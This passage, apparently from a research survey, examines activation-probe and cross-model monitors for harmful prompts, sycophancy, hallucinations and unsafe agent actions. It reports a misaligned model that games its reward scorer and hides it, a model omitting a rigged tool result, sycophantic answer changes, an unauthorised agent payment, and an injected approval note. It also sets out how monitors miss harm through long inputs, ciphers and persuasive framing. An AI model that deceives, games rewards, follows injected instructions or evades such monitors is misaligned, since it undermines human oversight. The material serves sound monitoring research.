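A transferred probe can keep its AUROC and still flag far more texts. At the default threshold of 0.5, Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, at most 3 percent of ordinary Alpaca instructions, and 29 to 42 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of those harmless OR-Bench prompts.

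OR-Bench selected these prompts because they sound harmful, so the rates in ordinary traffic would be much lower. The rates matter most for users whose work involves such language, such as nurses, security researchers and crime writers. Automated moderation assigned the labels, and some of the "harmless" prompts may be debatable.

A threshold chosen on one dataset can fail on another. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because they gave those prompts lower scores. A developer therefore has to reset the threshold for each new source of text and each new reading model.

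Varied and matched training data did not remove these errors either. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but classified the same message without the word "emergency" as low-stakes. Reassuring words could also make it classify a high-stakes message as low-stakes, as with a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering".

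### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

To move a probe between unrelated models, a researcher first has to describe their activations in a common form. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, did this with 48 neutral anchor prompts, which every model processes. The method replaces an activation a with its similarity to the activations a₁ to a₄₈ of the anchors:

r(a) = (cos(a, a₁), cos(a, a₂), …, cos(a, a₄₈))

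The cosine is 1 if two activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Every model gives 48 numbers, whatever the length of its vectors, and the first number is always the similarity to the first anchor. A probe trained on one model's numbers can then classify another's.

Nyoma tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B on 24 facts that the models either stated honestly or lied about as part of a role-play. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had a mean AUROC of 0.933. The mean fell to 0.821 in a harder test, where probes trained on lies from the role-play were tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse.

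The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, so a probe could have used length to tell them apart. To rule this out, Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the results involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe scored almost every honest answer higher than the lies.

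Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, so this collapse does not prove that the original probe relied on length. The successful results are also uncertain. Only the honest prompts had filler, so the probe could have learned to treat filler as a sign of honesty. As in Bajwa and Poesio's experiment, the probe may also have detected the instruction to lie. The experiment makes transfer between unrelated models plausible, but it used too few facts and too small models to justify relying on such transfer. For most developers, training a new probe on the new reading model is safer, and it takes little work if they have kept the labelled texts.

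### How to check a claim that a monitor generalises

The first check is whether the researchers held out whole sources. All texts from the test source should be absent from training, including copies and rewritten versions in other collections. The source should also play no part in the choice of layer, prompt or threshold. The best results of Natarajan and colleagues and of Yoo and Skapars don't meet this condition, so they fall short as estimates of real performance. The test source should contain both harmful and harmless texts, because recall on a purely harmful set doesn't measure false alarms. Results for each source are more useful than an average. Fomin's probe, for example, averaged 81.8 percent accuracy on held-out datasets but caught only 42.8 percent of HarmBench.

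The second check is to repeat the comparison with a bag-of-words classifier on the held-out source, because the probe's advantage can shrink there. Tsatsos's probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by only 0.03 on OR-Bench with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader.

The third check is whether the number of tokens alone gives an AUROC well above or below 0.5. If it does, the probe may be using length. Researchers can control for this by pairing each harmful text with a harmless one from the same source whose length is within, say, 10 percent, dropping unpaired texts, and recomputing the probe's AUROC. Real texts of similar length are better for this than texts padded with filler, because the filler can itself become a cue.

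## What is lost when the reader did not write the text

Varied and well-matched training data can help a cross-model monitor handle unfamiliar subjects, but the monitor still has only the text to work from. The reading model computes its activations from the words alone, and they differ from those the writing model computed while producing the reply. This difference matters only if the writing model's computation holds information about its behaviour that a reader cannot recover from the same transcript.

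### The same text always gets the same score

A cross-model monitor's score depends only on the transcript, the reading model and the probe. Suppose a user describes a quarrel, hints that the narrator was in the wrong, and asks two models for a verdict. Both agree with the hint, in identical words. One would have given the same verdict without the hint, while the other changed its verdict to please the user. Because the transcripts are identical, the monitor gives them the same score. On a test made up of such pairs, the monitor's AUROC would be exactly 0.5 with any reading model and any probe.

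This doesn't hinder judging harmful content, but it does limit what a probe can detect about the writing model's hidden state. The limit is less strict than the example suggests, because an operator usually knows which model wrote a text and can train the probe on labels for that model. The probe can then learn, for instance, that this model often gives in to users on questions about family quarrels.

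A model's activations follow from its weights and the text it has processed, so monitors work almost as well on a replayed transcript as on the live run. The random vector that Oldfield and colleagues added to a model's activations was an exception, because neither the weights nor the text determined its sign. In ordinary use, a cross-model reader mainly lacks the writing model's weights, so how much it misses depends on how specific the behaviour is to those weights.

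### Rereading a conversation in an altered context

The sycophancy experiment by Oldfield and colleagues measures part of this loss. Four models judged online anecdotes after a hint from the user, each answering with a single token, A or B, and no written reasoning. To get the labels, the researchers also ran each anecdote without the hint. They kept the cases where the answer given with the hint matched it, and labeled a case 1 if the model had answered differently without the hint and 0 otherwise.

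A second task used prompt injection. A model retrieved a proposed code change and had to accept or reject it. The retrieved data included a note claiming that a human had already approved the change and telling the model to accept it. The monitor had to find the accepted changes that the model would have rejected without the note. The task used only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted nearly everything or rejected nearly everything.

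The monitors were LoRA adapters that switch on only after the conversation has ended. In each affected part of the model, the calculation becomes

h′ = (W + m(α/R)BA)h

Here h is the input, W is the model's frozen weight matrix, and B and A are thin matrices whose product is the adapter. R is the adapter's rank, which was 1 in the main experiments, and α scales its effect. The switch m is 0 for every token of the conversation and 1 from a special monitor token onward. A question follows that token, such as whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and the monitor's score is computed from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The adapter cannot change the conversation's activations, so it learns only how to use them. Unlike a probe on one vector, it can use all tokens and many layers, so a poor choice of layer is less likely to explain poor results.

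To test whether the original computation mattered, the researchers trained more monitors on three altered versions of each transcript. Each monitor had to predict the behaviour in the original run.

- In the paraphrased version, another model had lightly reworded the user's text. In the code task, the retrieved data also had a different format.
- The serialised version kept the words but put the whole conversation into a single user message, with tags to mark who had written what.
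- The system-prompted version kept both the words and the chat format, and added an opening instruction explaining that the conversation was a replay.

The table gives the mean AUROC over five training runs. The first four columns of figures are for the hint task and the last two for the injection task.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-14B, injection | Gemma-4-12B, injection |
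|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model asked, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Logit margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original computation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

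On the hint task, monitors given the same words in an altered context scored 0.95 to 0.97, close to those given the original computation. The original computation's lead over the best altered version was at most 0.014 on either task. The lead was positive for every model, but its margin of error included zero for Gemma-4-12B on the hint task. The difference can look somewhat larger with a fixed threshold. For Qwen3-32B on the hint task, F1 was 0.86 with the original computation and 0.82 with the best altered version.

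Paraphrasing lowered scores much more, to between 0.87 and 0.91 on the hint task. Some of this drop has little to do with activations. In 13 to 17 percent of the test cases, rewording the anecdote changed the label, because the model answered the reworded version differently when there was no hint. A monitor reading the reworded text is then scoring a case in which the model behaved differently.

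The logit margin in the table needs no training. It is the log-probability of the answer the model did not give minus that of the answer it gave. If the model chose the hinted answer with a probability of 0.6, the margin is ln 0.4 − ln 0.6 = −0.41. With a probability of 0.99, it is −4.6. A margin near zero means the model barely preferred the hinted answer and might well have answered differently without the hint. The margin scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the hint task, so outsiders can get some of the benefit of access to the model from a closed service that returns token probabilities. But it requires a choice between fixed answers, and on the injection task it was close to guessing for Qwen3-14B. For Gemma-4-12B on the same task, it scored slightly higher than the monitor with the original computation, although the difference was within the margin of error and that monitor had only about 2,600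 training examples.

Access to the original computation helped the monitors more in the cases where paraphrasing changed the label. All the monitors did worse on these cases, with the logit margin's AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the remaining cases. But the monitors with the original computation had the highest mean score for every model, and often a larger lead than before. The model was probably close to switching its answer in these cases, so small details of its computation decided the outcome. The paraphrased monitors are at an unfair disadvantage here because their version of each case has the opposite label, so the serialised and system-prompted monitors are the better comparison.

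In another test on Qwen3-14B, the monitor received only the conversation without the hint and had to predict whether a hint would change the model's answer. The original computation helped here too. Since the model had not yet received a hint, the advantage can't come only from traces left when a hint changes its answer.

These results are only indirect evidence about cross-model reading, because in every altered version the model that wrote the answer also reread it. They show that an investigator who still has the writing model loses little by working from stored transcripts. This experiment doesn't measure how much more is lost when the investigator also lacks the writing model's weights and has to use a different model.

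### Predicting another model's mistakes

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did change the reading model. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the question's last token. Some probes used activations from the model that would answer, and others used activations from a different model that had processed the same question. The main comparison involved Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on three datasets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

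Over all questions, a model's own activations were not consistently better than another model's at predicting its answers. Gemma's activations predicted Gemma's factual answers somewhat better than the other models' activations did, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' answers. This suggests that Gemma's activations are more informative in general, rather than containing special information about Gemma.

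The researchers suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a difference. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematics problems. A probe on Llama's activations can therefore predict Qwen's success fairly well by detecting whether Llama can answer. So the researchers tested the same trained probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

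On these questions, a model's own activations did better than another model's for factual knowledge. In a version of the test that added the larger Qwen3-32B as another possible reader, the three smaller models' own activations beat the best outside reader by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers, and by 0.030 to 0.081 using the best layer for each. This advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers and grew from there, which fits the idea that each model retrieves facts from its own memory. A model's own activations had no advantage in mathematics, probably because much the same things make a problem hard for every model.

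The factual advantage is real but of little practical use by itself, because even the model's own activations score not far from guessing. Ashuach and colleagues report each lead both as a difference in score and as a share of the distance between the outside reader's score and a perfect 1, so the scores can be worked out. On TriviaQA, Gemma's lead of 0.034 was 6.8 percent of that distance, so the outside reader must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own activations about 0.53. For all three models and all three factual collections, the same calculation gives the model's own activations an average of only 0.50 to 0.57.

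The test on disagreements also puts the outside reader at a disadvantage. If a probe on Llama's activations relies partly on whether Llama can answer, that information is misleading on every question where Llama and Qwen differ. The test is therefore good at revealing model-specific information, but it exaggerates the loss on ordinary questions. All these probes also made their predictions before there was an answer, whereas a monitor that checks outputs can compare the finished answer with what the reading model has learned.

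### Finding false statements in another model's answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested that situation in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled each detail as supported or not. The researchers then trained a monitor on each model's activations, again with LoRA adapters, to score every token. A detail's score was the highest score of any token in it, because only the last digits may be wrong in a phrase such as "born in 2002".

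Each monitor was trained on its own model's answers and then tested on the answers of the other four. Its scores were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on its own model's answers. For comparison, the main monitors for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, which were trained on answers from all five models, scored 0.89 and 0.90 on their own models' answers. So the monitors must have relied mostly on signs of falsehood that do not depend on which model wrote the text.

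The size of the reading model mattered more here than in the SIREN tests. Larger readers did better on every writing model's answers, and all readers did worse on answers from larger writing models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's answers may contain correct facts that a small reader never learned and so can't distinguish from made-up ones. Larger readers also had larger adapters, which may explain some of their advantage. Still, a developer who wants to check a strong closed model for false statements should probably use the largest open reader the budget allows.

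The labels contain errors, which could hide small differences between readers. A human annotator agreed with Claude's label in 84 percent of 50 cases. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81 percent of the errors and wrongly marked 16 percent of the unchanged details.

The same study also varied which model wrote the training text. A monitor on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02. One labelled collection can serve several reading models, which is useful because labelling long answers by web search is expensive. McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations, which were trained entirely on text by GPT-4o, are further evidence that the training text can come from another model.

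Both results concern properties of the text. A false date is false whoever wrote it, so its label stays valid when another model processes the text. A label for intent to deceive, however, describes the model that wrote the text. Another model's activations reflect what it computes while reading about or continuing a deception, which may differ from what the same model computes when it deceives. Obeso and colleagues' result is not evidence that such labels carry over equally well.

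A separate reading model also has a practical advantage when the monitor uses adapters. Adapters that are active while the writing model produces its answer can change that answer, so Obeso and colleagues had to add a training penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Adapters on a separate reading model can change its behaviour freely, because nobody uses the text it would write.

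### A judgement of the request or a plan to refuse

Even when a monitor reads the writing model's own activations, its score may reflect different things. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) separate two of them in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, which deals with prompts rather than outputs. They write a model's harm score for a prompt x as

s(x) = aJ(x) + bP(x) + ε

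J is a judgement of how harmful the request is, P is the model's tendency to refuse it, and ε is noise. J and P are correlated in most test data because models refuse most openly harmful requests. The researchers therefore looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered.

Take two models, A and B, and only the prompts on which they disagree. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score separates the prompts A refused from those it answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. Then

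Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both models give every prompt the same score, Π is 0. Suppose the shared score ranks A's refusals above A's answers 70 percent of the time. B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, so the same score ranks B's refusals correctly only 30 percent of the time, and 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. A positive value means each model's score follows that model's own decisions. A cross-model monitor that uses one reading model for both always has a Π of 0.

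The researchers applied this test to 15 open models with Latent Guard, a published method that compares a prompt's activations with the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts at every layer. At the last token of the user's request, Π was 0.04, so the score was almost entirely a judgement that the models shared. At the last template token before the reply, Π was 0.23. For comparison, Π was 0.45 for the probability that a model's reply opens with a refusal, which comes directly from the model's decision.

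They then compared monitors with the simplest detector of harmful prompts, the model's own refusals. The test used 2,248 prompts reworded to mislead, such as harmful requests with a respectable-sounding justification and harmless ones with alarming words. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, about one in twenty. The table shows the median percentage of harmful prompts caught.

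| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32 |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23 |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 32 |
| Neural-network probe, end of the request | 36 |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | 35 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44 |

The sentence embeddings are vectors from a separate, much smaller model that processes only the prompt. The neural network that used them performed about as well as the two probes, which were trained on the same 4,000 prompts. A linear probe clearly outperformed a similar classifier on embeddings only for harmful requests with a persuasive justification. Its AUROC was 0.11 higher there, but this required 2,000 labelled examples of each class.

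Latent Guard caught the most when applied at the token just before the reply, but Mishra and colleagues attribute its lead to a finer measurement of the model's decision to refuse. Monitors built specifically to detect refusal did equally well at that token. A linear probe trained there got worse with more examples of harm. It beat the model's refusals by 8 points with 100 examples per class, but fell 2.5 points behind them with 2,000.

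Part of the lead also comes from the researchers counting refusals by searching replies for set phrases. An audit of 135 harmful prompts counted as answered found that only 13 replies gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals in different words. A monitor that flagged those prompts had often detected a refusal that the phrase list had missed. Better labels would raise the refusals' score and make it harder for any monitor to beat.

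This is fairly encouraging for cross-model reading, because another model, or even a sentence embedding, can reproduce most of what a model's activations contain about the harmfulness of a request. Only the model itself can supply its plan to refuse, but that plan is a poor safety check. If a persuasive prompt convinces the model to answer, the plan disappears, and a monitor that relies on it no longer flags the output. A cross-model monitor doesn't read the plan, so it can't simply copy the model's decision.

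A second model reading the text makes its own decision, but the same misleading wording can still lead it to the same mistake. One prompt presented a request about forged invoices as fraud prevention. Gemma-3-12B answered it, and neither the monitors on its activations nor Llama Guard 3 flagged it. For each of the three models the researchers examined closely, the model answered between 366 and 568 of the 750 persuasive prompts that neither Latent Guard, at either position, nor Llama Guard 3 flagged.

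### Putting activations into words

Probes and adapters give a score, but some other methods describe an activation in words. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consist of two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short English text, and the other estimates the original activation from that text. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In principle, such descriptions could show an investigator what a model computed but did not include in its output.

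A description can also repeat what was in the input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to answer from activations was right 64 percent of the time on average, the same as the ordinary model given the text. With Ministral-8B, the ordinary model given the text did better, at 68 percent to 61. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model had learned rather than what the model under study had learned.

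When Ministral was trained to describe Llama's activations, it answered between 0 and 20 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the subject, while Llama answered 41 to 84 percent correctly using its own activations. At least with this method, then, getting one model to use another's activations is much harder than getting it to use the text.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets a harder test, in which a method must predict whether a specific edit to a prompt will change how often a model behaves in a certain way. An edit counts as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and ineffective if the change was at most 15. Oldfield and colleagues report that methods with access to activations predicted no better than methods without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly concede that a language model with the full input would probably score high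 on all of their measurements. Their descriptions also contain many false details, although the general themes are more reliable.

### When the text does not show intent

The case for reading the writing model's own activations is strongest when the model's intent matters and the text looks innocent. For example, a model may be aware that it is being tested, which could make it behave better than usual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response by Claude Opus 4.6 and checked whether any description of the model's activations at those tokens mentioned a test. This flagged more than 5 percent of the transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test in writing. It flagged 4 percent of ordinary coding sessions. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same.

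This is good evidence that the activations contain something related to being tested. It is weaker evidence that a reader of the text would miss it, because the study did not ask another model to guess from the same transcripts, and contrived scenarios are often easy to recognize. The researchers acknowledge that asking Claude a follow-up question might also work, but they prefer activations because a question can prompt the model to draw conclusions it hadn't reached while writing, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

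Their audit of a deliberately misaligned model makes a better case. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. A monitor that checks a single reply for harm has no reason to flag chocolate in a recipe. Using the descriptions of the model's activations, AI agents could work out why it behaved this way without access to its training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. However, the describing model had started as a copy of the misaligned one, so some of what it reported may have come from its own weights instead of the activation it was given. A cross-model reader would have neither the misaligned model's activations nor weights copied from it.

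In other cases, the misconduct is visible in the text and the activations help explain it. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned something else. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that answer, and a separate analysis of its internal computation supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A cross-model monitor with only the transcript could have flagged the reply for review, but the reviewer would have had no direct way to tell whether Claude had planned to deceive or had worked out the answer in advance.

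## Long conversations, streaming and agents

A monitor that catches a harmful passage in a short reply can miss the same passage in a long text, because it must reduce the activations of every token to one score. This can happen whichever model reads the text. It matters more as AI systems process whole collections of files and act over many steps.

### A few harmful tokens among many

Suppose a linear probe gives each token of a 200-token answer its own score. Ten tokens, which name a poison and its dose, score +3, and the other 190 score −2. The average is

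(10 × 3 + 190 × (−2)) / 200 = −1.75

and σ(−1.75) = 0.15, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 passes the answer. With only ten harmless tokens around the same passage, the average would be +0.5 and the probability 0.62, enough for a flag. The maximum is +3 in both cases, which gives a probability of 0.95 regardless of length.

Taking the maximum token score instead makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. Suppose one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent. The monitor would then flag 2 percent of harmless 200-token answers, 63 percent of harmless 10,000-token answers and practically every harmless text of 900,000 tokens. Real errors tend to cluster, so the rate would rise more slowly with length.

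As a compromise, a monitor can use a rolling mean, which averages the scores in every stretch of, say, ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. If the ten harmful tokens are next to each other, the result is +3. A lone harmless token that scores +3 among tokens at −2 gives −1.5, so it causes no alarm. But if the harmful tokens are spread out, one in every twenty, no stretch scores above −1.5, and the monitor misses them.

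### Probes for very long inputs to Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind dealt with this problem. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the deployed model itself, to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They check only what users send, not the model's replies. But Gemini did not write those inputs, so the lessons about length should also apply to a cross-model monitor.

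The task is difficult because many harmless requests, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, resemble attacks. The researchers trained the probes on short inputs and on conversations with several turns, and set the thresholds on other short inputs. They made the long test inputs by surrounding a request with related code from public repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

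A linear probe that averages over tokens missed 14 percent of the short attacks and 99 percent of the long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight each token should get, went from 10 percent to 88. It computes

s = Σⱼ wⱼ (v · yⱼ), with wⱼ = exp(q · yⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · yₖ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of token j after a small neural network, v gives the token's score and q sets its weight. The full probe adds several such sums, called heads, each with its own v and q. The weights in a head add up to 1, so enough harmless tokens can outweigh the harmful ones even if each has little weight. Suppose q · y is 5 for the ten harmful tokens in the example and 0 for the rest. Among 200 tokens, the harmful ones get 89 percent of the weight and the score is +2.4. Among 900,000 tokens, they get 0.16 percent and the score is −1.99.

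The researchers tried two main fixes. MultiMax takes the highest token score in each head instead of a weighted average. The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest one. The table gives error rates in percent. The moving average in the second row gives half its weight to the newest token, so after a run of tokens at −2, a single token at +3 raises the average to +0.5.

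| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 | 9.8 |
| Rolling attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
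| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |

MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82 percent of the harmless long inputs, too many for practical use. The rolling attention probe missed few attacks and raised few false alarms, without training on long texts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for texts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the training hardware's memory. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also produced probes that rely on maxima.

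Even with its better pooling, the rolling attention probe missed 26 percent of the attacks that developed over several turns, and 42 percent of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. In such cases, the harm may not be apparent in any one passage. Attention can carry information from earlier turns into a ten-token window, but this helps only if the model has connected the turns.

Length also causes problems for monitors that answer in words. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted as a judge, missed 55 percent of the long attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6 percent. On the study's overall measure, which penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, Flash had an error of 2.04 percent and the rolling attention probe 2.64 percent. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of this probe outperforms all the language models, but they report an error of 2.50 percent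 for it, which is higher than Flash's. The error margins are wide, so the safest conclusion is that the best probes come close to a good prompted judge. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini.

Very long inputs pose an additional problem for a cross-model monitor, because they may not fit in the reading model's context window. Llama-3.1-8B accepts about 128,000 tokens, so a 900,000-token text would have to be split into at least seven pieces. The monitor would then miss any harm that depends on connecting one piece with another.

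### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

A streaming monitor scores a reply as the model generates it, so an operator can stop the reply before the user receives all of it. Each score is based only on the text so far, and each new token is another chance for a false alarm.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, start from the streaming probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. That probe averages token scores over the latest 16 tokens, and its training gives the most weight to the highest-scoring windows. He and colleagues argue that this teaches a probe to react to a few technical terms, so it flags biologists and chemists who use them for legitimate reasons. Their own probe trains on the average of the eight highest windows:

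s = (s̄₁ + s̄₂ + … + s̄₈) / 8

A harmful text then needs several high windows, and a harmless one has to keep even its eight most suspicious windows low. For harmless texts only, the training also penalises suspicious windows whose scores differ widely from one another. In use, the monitor smooths the window scores with a running average:

ŝₜ = 0.1 s̄ₜ + 0.9 ŝₜ₋₁

The running average is less jumpy than the window score but reacts a little more slowly. If the window score jumps from −2 to +3 and stays there, the running average becomes positive after five tokens.

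With Llama-3.1-8B on biological threats, the new method raised AUROC only from the earlier streaming probe's 97.4 percent to 98.2 percent. But at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught about a third more harmful exchanges. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore use a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 percent, on a logarithmic scale.

The results depend strongly on the choice of harmless test texts. When these were ordinary chats, the new probe scored 96.0 on this stricter measure, and the researchers' implementation of the rolling attention probe from the Gemini study scored 93.4. When the harmful and harmless texts were all conversations about biology, the scores fell to 68.3 and 19.6. A probe that uses a window to find a short harmful passage in a long text can therefore still flag expert vocabulary as harmful, like the probes in earlier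 sections that relied on topic.

The researchers' explanation for the gain is less certain than the gain. The 16-token windows overlap, so each token belongs to up to 16 of them, and one strong keyword could raise the scores of all eight top windows. In the chemistry tests, switching to eight windows improved the score on Llama from 78.9 to 81.0, a difference within the variation between training runs. The researchers also acknowledge that long, harmless discussions full of technical terms still cause errors.

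The method has no clear advantage on short texts. Simpler pooling often did better on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes test sets, whose texts average about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the biology and chemistry exchanges. A fine-tuned text classifier scored 74.0 on the high-stakes sets and the new probe scored 66.5, while the two were level on biology.

One of the experiments, designed for another purpose, shows a limit of cross-model reading. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to understand harmful exchanges written in letter ciphers. A probe trained on the original Llama worked on the fine-tuned model without retraining, with an AUROC of up to 98.85 percent. When the original Llama processed the same ciphered texts, the AUROC was only about 60 percent. The original Llama was in the position of a cross-model reader that doesn't know a code shared by the user and the writing model.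 Such a reader can't recognise the harm, though an operator could still treat unreadable text as suspicious.

### SIREN as a streaming monitor

SIREN, the classifier that combines selected activations from all layers, also works on unfinished text. Jiao and colleagues average the activations of all tokens so far and apply the classifier unchanged after every new token. They compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model redesigned for streaming and trained with labels for individual tokens.

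The test used the annotated reasoning traces from Think. SIREN had caught more of them than Qwen3Guard-Stream by the end of the unsafe part, and also 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens later. Reading with Qwen3-0.6B worked better than reading with Qwen3-4B, and the researchers have no firm explanation for this.

The comparison covers only unsafe traces, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Because all the traces began with a harmful prompt, a monitor that flagged the topic from the first token would have scored perfectly. Jiao and colleagues show one example in which SIREN's score stays low while the model deliberates and rises when the model starts writing an insult, but SIREN would still need to be tested on harmless traces.

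Averaging everything written so far also makes a monitor slower to react as the text gets longer. With the scores used earlier, after 500 harmless tokens at −2, a linear probe's average needs 334 harmful tokens at +3 to turn positive, while a ten-token rolling mean needs five. SIREN passes its average through a neural network, so it may not follow this arithmetic exactly, but anyone using it this way should first test it on long replies with a harmful passage near the end.

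### Reading an agent's whole trajectory

An AI agent uses tools to search, edit files, send messages or make payments. Its trajectory is the record of its instructions, messages, tool calls and results. A trajectory can be unsafe even if every message in it looks harmless. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorised only a review.

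The TACIT monitor puts the trajectory into the reading model's chat template, including the system prompt, the tool schemas (descriptions of what each tool does and what input it takes) and all the turns in their original order. The reading model processes everything in one pass. A logistic probe then uses either the last token's activation or the average over tokens, whichever works better on validation data. In Qwen3-4B, the selected layer was the 22nd of 36. A more elaborate version combines selected activation values from several layers, as SIREN does.

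Jiao and Anderson distinguish harmful content, which appears openly in a request or action, from unsafe tool use, which depends on whether an action fits its context. They tested each with matched pairs of trajectories. In the tool-use pairs, all messages and the final action were identical, but in the unsafe version, the schema of the tool the agent called was missing information. They measured how often a monitor gave the unsafe version the higher score, where guessing would give 0.5 on average.

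The verdicts of three guard models scored above 0.7 on harmful content but no better than chance on tool use. A direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94 percent of the tool-use pairs correctly, and a direction in general-purpose models' activations ranked up to 98 percent. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, the score was close to chance, so the shorter input alone does not explain the result. However, these pairs cover only one narrow kind of unsafe tool use. The direction may represent an incomplete description of the tool in use, which is different from an unsafe action such as an unauthorised payment.

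The directions for harmful text and unsafe actions were almost at right angles, and each was worse at ranking pairs for the other risk. A monitor trained only on harmful text may therefore miss unsafe actions, so its training data should include both.

Jiao and Anderson then trained TACIT on six collections of labelled trajectories. The table shows macro F1, averaged over the collections. For the second column of scores, they tested TACIT on each collection after training it on only the other five. Both columns use the released versions of the guards, including AgentDoG, which was built for agents.

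| Monitor | Familiar collections | Collection held out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B, linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT on Qwen3-4B, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| TACIT on Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | 81.6 | 58.3 |
| TACIT on Llama-3.1-8B, several layers | 85.4 | 63.5 |

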